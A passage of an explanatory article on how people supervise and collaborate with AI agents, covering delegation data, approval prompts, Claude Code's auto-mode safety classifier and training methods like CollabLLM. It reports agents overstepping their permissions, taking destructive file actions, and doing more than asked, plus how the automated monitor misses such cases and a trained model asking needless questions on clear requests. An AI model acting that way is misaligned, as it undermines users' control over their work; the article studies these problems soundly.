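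Claude Code users also tend to choose stronger models. Opus, Anthropic's more capable model class, handled 54 percent of Claude Code sessions and 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used Sonnet, a smaller model, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

That is plausible, but the data can't prove it, because nobody assigned people to products at random. Someone who already knows what a blog post should say might give Claude Code one long instruction, while someone who is still thinking might prefer to chat. In the Sonnet comparison, some of the 0.26 points may also come from differences in the tasks. But the comparison group includes Cowork, which is also an agent, so a comparison with chat alone might show a larger gap.

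The difference of 0.37 on a five-point scale may understate the change for the writer, as the blog posts illustrate. Someone who goes through 13 rounds has a dozen chances to change the argument, reject a paragraph or discover what they think, while someone who types one prompt gets a finished article to accept or fix.

People don't always do less when the AI does more. Anthropic compared work conversations in chat and Cowork about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those about tasks from the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude wrote about a third more per turn, and users took about one and a half times as many turns. The kinds of output for which users leave the most to Claude also use the most computing power, so Anthropic, as the seller, has an interest in how much people delegate.

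### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people hand over, which the 1-to-5 rating doesn't show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to itself.

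On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took around 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and produced an average of 2,400 words of output. It took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where the user kept control of execution, and about 16 where Claude did most of the planning as well as the execution.

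This supports giving each stage its own level of autonomy. In a typical session, the user is roughly a collaborator on the plan and an approver, or perhaps just an observer, of the code.

The percentages give every decision equal weight, so deciding whether to store customers' medical records counts the same as naming a file. The sample also excludes automated sessions, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People's share of the planning across all use of Claude Code must therefore be lower than 70 percent, unless the people who set up the automated sessions did an unusual amount of planning beforehand.

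The other main result is about users' expertise, which Claude rated from each transcript by how well the user seemed to understand the task. This is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the case the script gets wrong.

| | Novice | More experienced users |
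|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all others) |

"Verified" means Claude judged the session a success and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupation group. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery.

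Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. People who know what they want can safely delegate more work at once.

Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two measures are not independent. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a session with a confident user may look more successful even if it wasn't. People who understand the work may also be more likely to ask for tests, which count as verification. These problems could inflate the gap, though they probably don't explain why novices gave up so much more often.

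A background in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, users in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. An agent that helps a lawyer build a tool to check contracts for missing clauses augments the lawyer, but it may also do work the firm would once have paid a programmer to do. Usage data can therefore show augmentation in one occupation while another loses work.

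### Counting automation and augmentation

The best-known figures from the Economic Index are its shares of "automation" and "augmentation". Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, describe how Claude sorts each conversation into one of five types. Two count as automation:

- Directive: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
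- Feedback loop: the user has Claude do a task and gives it feedback as needed.

The remaining three count as augmentation:

- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds.
- Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work.

Anthropic applies these labels to its chat service and to its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their software. The chat figures up to November 2025 come from Anthropic (2026). PPC Land, a trade publication, reported the February 2026 share.

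| Month | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | sharply lower |

Chat and the API use the same family of models, so the contrast between them suggests that the form of a product matters, but some of the contrast is an artifact of how API use is recorded. Anthropic sees each API record as one prompt and one reply, with no link to earlier exchanges. If a person works with Claude for an hour inside another company's app, each record from that hour can look like an order that Claude carried out.

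The mix of products in the API sample also changes over time. The sample includes Claude Code, which splits one coding job into many small requests and has grown to a large share of the traffic. The sharp fall in API automation in February 2026 may therefore reflect that shift more than any change in how businesses use AI.

The chat trend is less certain than it looks as well. When Appel and colleagues had two versions of Claude label the same August conversations, the newer version classified 49 percent as automation and the older one 45 percent. For November, Anthropic used a third version and got 45 percent. So the fall in automation that autumn is no bigger than the difference between two labelers. (The directive share fell further, from 39 to 32 percent, so some of the change may be real.)

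Automation in this sense also differs from autonomy. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French. This is directive, so it counts as automation, but it leaves Claude very little to decide. Building a website with Claude over ten rounds would usually count as augmentation, even if Claude chose the layout, the code and most of the text.

The boundary between automation and augmentation can be thin. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which it counts as automation, is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it "more casual". If the user were slightly more involved, this would be task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

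Many of these conversations have nothing to do with a job. According to Anthropic, 42 percent of chats in February 2026 were personal and 12 percent were coursework. A student who asks about photosynthesis adds to the augmentation share without making any worker more capable. Chat data can also miss full automation, because a company that has handed a whole process to software no longer has an employee there to start a chat.

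People who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directive requests than newer users, although Anthropic had expected experienced users to delegate more. The experienced users also had more success, even on the same narrowly defined tasks. People may learn to work with the AI rather than hand everything over, or those who used it differently may have given up and left the sample.

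### Customer support under two designs

Customer support is one of the occupations in which Anthropic sees a high share of tasks in automated API workflows, including help with payments and bills. Companies have tried both copilots and agents for this job, and outsiders can examine the results.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a copilot in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data on 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The system followed each customer chat as it happened and suggested replies and technical documents. Only the worker saw the suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them, which made the worker an operator in Feng and colleagues' terms.

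The company introduced the tool gradually, so the three economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. The gains went mainly to less experienced and less skilled workers, who improved in both speed and quality. Workers with two months of experience who had the tool did about as well as workers with more than six months who didn't. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

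Klarna, a Swedish payments company, instead had an AI agent talk to customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, which uses OpenAI's models, had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, or 2.3 million conversations. Customers resolved their issues in less than two minutes, down from 11, and were about as satisfied as with human staff. Klarna said the assistant was doing as much work as 700 full-time employees.

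These were Klarna's own figures, and it had reasons to impress investors. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said it had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

Klarna added support staff but kept the assistant as an agent that still handled most of the routine chats. The new hiring began as a small pilot with remote workers on flexible schedules, though some commentators took it as proof that replacing support staff had failed. By November 2025, the company was claiming that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time employees.

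A rough calculation shows how differently the two designs affect the need for staff. It's reasonable to assume that the number of customer problems stays the same, since few people have more problems because support is cheaper. If so, a company using the copilot, with its 15 percent gain, needs about 87 workers for every 100 it had. With an agent that closes two thirds of the chats, it would need 33 if the remaining chats took no longer than average. The real number would be higher if those chats take longer, which they probably do because the agent handles the easy ones. The copilot may also eliminate jobs, but far fewer than the agent.

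Besides design, the cases differ in the company, the generation of AI and the questions asked, and fixing business software is often harder than checking on a refund. Klarna may have been able to automate so much because its customers ask simpler questions. If so, the simpler work explains part of the gap that the calculation attributes to design.

The two designs also have different users. At the software company, the support worker used the AI and could overrule it, while at Klarna the customer uses it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a customer who answers the assistant's questions and chooses between two refund options might rate as a consultant or even a collaborator, but the support worker who once handled that refund doesn't appear at all. Someone judging an agent's effect on work therefore has to ask whose involvement the product preserves. Klarna's remaining staff get involved only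 when a customer asks for them or the assistant passes a case on, so their part in the work depends on how the company designs that handoff.

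## Designing approvals, interruptions and handoffs

A handoff is the point at which control of a task passes from the AI to a person or back, as it does between Klarna's assistant and its support staff. A coding agent may hand back control dozens or hundreds of times a day through approval prompts, which ask a person to allow a single action, such as running a command.

Designers add approvals, interruptions and handoffs so that someone can catch the AI's mistakes. This only works if the person is paying attention and knows the task well enough to spot them. Researchers studying industrial automation noticed decades ago that people who no longer do the work tend to lose both the attention and the knowledge.

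### Why people take over badly

In the automated plants of the early 1980s, computers handled normal conditions while human operators watched and took over when something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that only someone already running the plant by hand can do that job well.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skill without practice, and they need more skill than usual when they take over because something has probably gone wrong.

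The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do so. Companies install the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask people to check those decisions. The operator can't verify each one and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

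Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied how drivers in a simulator took back control from a self-driving car. In one condition the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. They steered more steadily and kept their eyes on the road more consistently when the automation switched off at regular intervals.

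Most studies measure the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which is easier to measure but can come half a minute before the driver is driving well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports an average of 2.72 seconds for this first response, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

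An average takeover time hides how long slower drivers need. In simulations described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. The engineers who ran the simulations advised designers to plan for the whole range. But a very early warning can also cause problems, according to Liang and colleagues, because drivers may lose alertness or dismiss it as a false alarm. Some cars on the road warn drivers too late. In the tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane.

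Unlike a car, an agent doing office work can usually stop and wait. This gives the person plenty of time to respond, but they may still lack the knowledge. For example, if an agent has spent an hour on the monthly accounts and asks whether a freight charge was a one-off, the controller can take all afternoon to answer but hasn't seen the invoices.

### Claude Code's change of default

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. On August 14, Anthropic switched new sessions on its individual and team plans to "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In auto mode, software reviews the actions instead of the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

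Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of the check works:

1. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later.
2. For almost everything else, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If that model flags the action, it considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.
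4. If it still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product hands the decision back to the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

When Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, the quick filter flagged 8.5 percent and the second look reduced that to 0.4 percent. The whole system missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

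Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change largely by how people used the previous default. It reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented.

The 97 percent approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says, so a user who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision, since the user may simply prefer another approach. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

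Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

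Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. At least for this task, adding the testers' review to the automated check would have added very little, raising the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The study has serious limits. It is Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. The testers worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose, and each saw only one planted command, which was obviously dangerous. The hard cases involve actions that are fine in one context and overstep in another. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work each reviewer would have held up. People who click quickly get through more prompts, which may partly explain the drop after 50 prompts.

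Developers with something at stake would probably do better than 13.6 percent, though it's hard to believe they would reach 89 percent after an afternoon of prompts. Some independent evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests. Those who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. But half of the 12 requests each person judged were unsafe, and the volunteers had no other work to do. Staying alert is much harder in a real project, where a dangerous request may come once in hundreds.

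Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Reviewing plans and results instead of actions

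If people are bad at judging a stream of commands but do challenge plans, a designer might let software check the commands and have people review the plan and the result. Some agents, such as Devin, already ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. This could help keep workers in charge, because they still make the planning decisions.

Each kind of review misses something, though:

| What the person reviews | What they can change | What they can miss |
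|---|---|---|
| Each action | Whether this step happens | How harmless-looking steps add up to something they ruled out |
| The plan | The goal, the approach and the limits | Questions that come up only after work has started |
| The result | Whether to accept, correct or reject it | Side effects, and choices that the result doesn't reveal |

The freight question belongs in the second row. "Compare spending with the budget and explain large differences" is a good plan, and the controller would approve it. The important decision comes later, when the agent finds the air shipment and has to guess why it happened.

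Looking only at results has a different weakness, because a command can delete data, or a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

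Users also lose some control when the commands go to an automated check. The check looks for dangerous or unauthorized actions, but a person may want to stop an action because it's a poor approach or because they would rather do that part themselves. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked, which a check for danger could easily miss.

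Anthropic itself calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who stop approving commands also lose the feel for the process that Bainbridge described. Approving commands is tedious, but without it they need another way to follow the agent's work.

### Approving less and interrupting more

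Experienced users seem to find one. Six months before the default changed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5 to about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically around 45 seconds.)

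Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because users wanted to take the next step themselves.

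That interpretation is reasonable, but interruptions could also rise without any increase in supervision, because users who once said no at a prompt have to interrupt instead when the prompts are gone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. And both figures are averages across users, so the people who approve everything automatically aren't necessarily the ones who interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90 percent of turns. Nobody measured how many of those turns contained a mistake, so we can't tell whether users should interrupt more often.

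Claude also stops on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35 percent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. These questions give the user a say in the work. But the figures don't measure whether Claude asked at the right times, and it may have asked unnecessary questions while guessing at something important.

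From this, Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that the test should be whether someone is in a position to monitor and intervene. The company would benefit if regulators agreed. The evidence on approval fatigue supports the case against requiring approval for every action. The proposed test is demanding, since a person who has an interrupt button but doesn't know what the agent is doing isn't really in a position to intervene.

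### Designs that let people step in

Two research prototypes show what it takes to meet that standard. Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, is an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Cocoa is a document editor in which scientists and an agent share research work.

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the user and the agent plan the task together. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then drafts a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the list, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts it. While the agent works, a progress bar shows which steps it has finished, and the user can open any step to see what it did. The web browser is visible on the same screen, and the user can pause the agent at any point, click around in the browser, and hand control back.

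Approval prompts depend on whether the action can be undone. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Some button clicks can't be undone, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

The hardest choice was when the agent should ask for help. Mozannar and colleagues told the agent to interrupt as little as possible, and only after its own attempts had failed. They settled on this by testing the system informally, because nobody had data on when to interrupt.

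They first tested the design with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person. On 162 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, the agent alone got 30.3 percent right. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, it got 51.9 percent right, though it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks.

The large 21.6-point gain appears to take very little human effort, but a real person who knows less than the simulated user, or who is busy with something else, would probably add less. The simulated user was an unusually good helper, with extra information that included a human-written plan for solving the task. It also supplied an answer when the agent failed to produce one, which happened in 18 percent of tasks, so some of the gain came from its own answers.

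The study with real people had only twelve participants, all new to the system. They spent an hour with it and supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it frequently.

The comments are more informative about the design than the scores. Participants liked editing the plan, mostly to add personal preferences that the agent couldn't have guessed. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions at the start, such as what their budget was. Participants welcomed approval prompts for payments, but half saw no need for one when the agent added something to a shopping cart. Some complained about having to approve changes to the plan that they had just requested, and some wanted a third option besides yes and no.

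The interface couldn't make participants check the agent's work. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

Magentic-UI mostly lets the agent decide when it needs a person, while *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) has the user decide beforehand. The agent proposes a plan inside the user's document, and the user assigns each step to themselves or to the agent. For a researcher who wants an overview of a new topic, the agent might search for themes, the researcher might then add papers they already know are important, and the agent might summarize the whole set. When the agent reaches the researcher's step, it stops and waits. The researcher can also correct any intermediate result, and the agent then redoes the steps that depend on it.

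Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window on questions from their own projects. Both interfaces used the same agent, so the comparison isolates the effect of the interface better than most.

| | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Could easily steer the system (median, out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4 | 4.5 |
| General usefulness (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
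| Share of session spent passively reading output | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Share of session spent working on output or doing their own steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |

The differences in steering and in how people spent their time were statistically significant, but the difference in ease of use was not. Participants completed 86 steps across all their plans and edited about a third of them. So people took a more active part when the interface made it easy, but they didn't find the results any more useful. Feng and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the quality of the research.

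In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent. Some were curious about what it could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do any steps themselves. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading and the central ideas. One kept the last step because they didn't trust the agent with the project's main innovation, which nobody had done before.

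The contrast suggests that a short test can underestimate how much of the work people want to keep, and that time pressure pushes them to delegate, though seven volunteers are far too few to settle either point. If an employer buys a product like Cocoa and then sets tight deadlines, workers may delegate more, as participants did in the lab.

### Signs of failure and their remedies

A high approval rate doesn't show whether users are approving actions reflexively, because careful users also approve nearly everything. Measuring how many planted mistakes people catch is more informative. Anthropic did this by changing only the text of a prompt. A company should run such tests sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. If users miss most of the planted mistakes, the company should ask for approval much less often and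 keep prompts for actions that nobody can undo. Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than the others did, possibly because they used agents more.

**Switching the prompts off.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. People often choose automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. It is better to confine the agent to a separate workspace where mistakes do little damage, and have it ask permission only when it needs to reach outside. An automated check can screen some of these outside actions, but *Do User-Authored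 Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which such systems missed some overreach when requests were ambiguous.

**Approving without knowing the consequences.** Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when people see more. In one of their scenarios, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine, except that it built the file from the raw invoices. Each of four groups of 20 people saw a different prompt:

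| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people took about twice as long and rated the work as much more demanding, so a designer can use detailed prompts only for a few important decisions. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it would also help to show whether the user could undo the action.

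When a user repeatedly has to correct an agent for doing too much, the plan probably never included the user's limits. The product can ask for those limits at the start, keep them on screen, and show any later change to the plan. It should also accept limited approvals, such as "yes, but only this file", so the user doesn't have to choose between approving too much and stopping the work.

Some of Magentic-UI's users found it hard to tell what the agent had done while they were busy elsewhere. A handoff should therefore include a short account of what the agent did, what it assumed and what the person needs to decide, with links to the evidence. A support worker who takes over a chat from an assistant needs the same account, or the customer has to explain everything again. If the system will go ahead unless the person objects, the deadline should give slow responders enough time, as a car's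 warning should.

When an agent rarely fails, people have little reason to check its work and may never step in. This was Bainbridge's original problem, and better prompts won't fix it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Cocoa's user steps are a version of this for office work. In the monthly report, the designer could have the controller explain large differences by default, even when the agent could draft the explanation, so that somebody opens the invoices at least once a month.

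## Training models to work with people

A designer can make an agent stop and wait for a person, but how well the agent uses the pause depends on its training. A model that was never rewarded for asking questions is unlikely to ask good ones.

Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same message, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. The raters never see how the conversation would have ended, so a full draft tends to look more helpful than a question. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that this discourages a model from asking for clarification or hedging when it isn't sure what the user wants.

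Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually involves no person. The developer picks math problems or programs with tests, the task description contains everything the model needs, and software checks the answer. A model can become very good at such tasks without ever finding out something only a user knows. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that more capable models aren't necessarily better collaborators, and that rating single replies can even make models worse at collaborating.

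Training also affects what a model does with a person's suggestions. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) proves that a model with standard preference training is generally not the best possible partner, unless its reward already captures how suggestions affect the outcome. It can ignore good suggestions or adopt bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, a group has four cards that show U, S, 8 and 9, and has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The model plans to turn over U, and its partner proposes the 8 as well. The 8 can't break the rule whatever is on its back, but the 9 can, so a good collaborator would turn over U and 9.

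The proposed remedy is to penalize the model when its answer differs from the one it would give if told that the suggestion won't help. This makes it harder to talk the model into a mistake. At work, it could both help and hinder, because employees also need the model to defer when they overrule it for a reason it has no information about.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed what the reward measures. They score a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes. Training works like this:

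1. The developer starts with a conversation in progress and a goal that the model can't see, such as a finished article the user has in mind.
2. The model writes several possible replies.
3. After each reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user, again a language model, knows the goal and has instructions to write the way the user has been writing. The software repeats this several times, because the conversation could go in different directions.
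4. The software scores each complete conversation.
5. The average of those scores becomes the reward for the reply.

The score for one conversation has three parts:

score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures the final product against a reference, for example by running tests on the code. Tokens are the small pieces of text that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The total penalty can't exceed 1, so a very long conversation doesn't outweigh everything else. For interactivity, another language model rates how engaging the conversation was from 0 to 1.

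If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the reply, *f* the simulated continuation and *g* the hidden goal, the reward for the reply is

reward(*m*) = E[ score(*h* + *m* + *f*, given *g*) ]

where E stands for the average over possible continuations. Simulating every conversation to its end would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues set a limit on the number of future turns. Two turns gave a good balance between results and cost.

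### A question that loses now and wins later

Suppose the controller from earlier asks a model to write the paragraph on freight costs for the monthly report. The controller knows that the supplier is going bankrupt and that more air shipments will follow, but doesn't mention it. The model could assume the shipment was a one-off and write the paragraph immediately, or it could ask whether to expect more. The numbers below are invented, with λ at 0.0005, so 100 tokens carry a penalty of 0.05.

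| | Task success | Token cost | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes at once: this reply only** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Controller spots the mistake, model rewrites | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Controller misses the mistake | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| **Average of the two conversations** | | | | **0.74** |
| **Asks first: this reply only** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
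| Controller explains, model writes | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Controller answers vaguely, model needs another round | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| **Average of the two conversations** | | | | **1.25** |

Writing the paragraph immediately scores higher than asking a question first if only the next reply is counted (0.60 to 0.49), because a question contains no paragraph. Asking first scores higher over the whole conversation (1.25 to 0.74), and would still do so without the interactivity rating (0.65 to 0.39).

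Wu and colleagues found something similar when a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model converted everything to lowercase and removed common words without checking with the user, and its code still failed after the user's correction. CollabLLM's first reply contained questions about these choices, and the code it then wrote passed every test. When Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies with different rewards, the ordinary model's reply rated higher on immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since one contained wrong code and the other contained none. CollabLLM's reply scored clearly higher only on rewards that took later turns into account.

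### What CollabLLM achieved

Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the same model before this training and with a version that had instructions to ask clarifying questions. These are the results for their main variant, with simulated users:

| Task | Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | Similarity to a reference article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
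| Coding | Pass rate on tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Competition math | Accuracy | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Task scores were on average 18.5 percent higher, and interactivity 46.3 percent higher, than for the version instructed to ask questions. The percentage gain in task scores is large because the scores were low, and the actual gains were two to four points. The gain in interactivity is unsurprising, since interactivity was part of the reward.

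CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification when there was no need. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the original model and 15 percent for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. But it also failed to answer 28 percent of the clear questions directly, while the original model failed to do so on 10 percent and GPT-4o on 4 percent. Rewarding the model for interactivity may have contributed to this.

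The study with real people is more useful. Its 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models, without knowing which. They took at least eight turns and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10. Those who used CollabLLM finished 10.4 percent faster than those who used the original model. Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *CollabLLM*, that the model saved 129 seconds per user compared with the best alternative, which implies sessions of about 20 minutes.

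The headline figure overstates the improvement in user ratings. Wu and colleagues report a 17.6 percent rise in user satisfaction, which matches the percentage-point difference in how many users called their document "very good" (56.9 percent with CollabLLM and 39.3 percent with the original model). Compared with the best alternative, CollabLLM raised average ratings by only 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, according to Microsoft. Only the participants judged the documents.

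Users' comments show why some preferred CollabLLM. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a CollabLLM user liked that it made them think of things they hadn't considered. Others had to repeat information they had already given. The version told to ask questions was the slowest of the three because it kept asking unnecessary ones, so just telling a model to ask more questions doesn't achieve the same result.

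### Predicting the user's objections

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, October 2026), the model chooses each round whether to ask the user a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if it predicts a complaint, it revises the draft, up to three times.

During training, a simulated user also replies to the drafts the model discarded, so the model can learn from its wrong predictions. The reward is task success minus a small penalty for the user's effort. Half of the penalty depends on the number of turns, 40 percent on how much the user reads, and 10 percent on how much the user writes.

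The penalty for effort is at most a hundredth of the maximum task score, but it can still matter because training compares a group of conversations about the same problem. If they all reach the right answer, their scores differ only because of effort.

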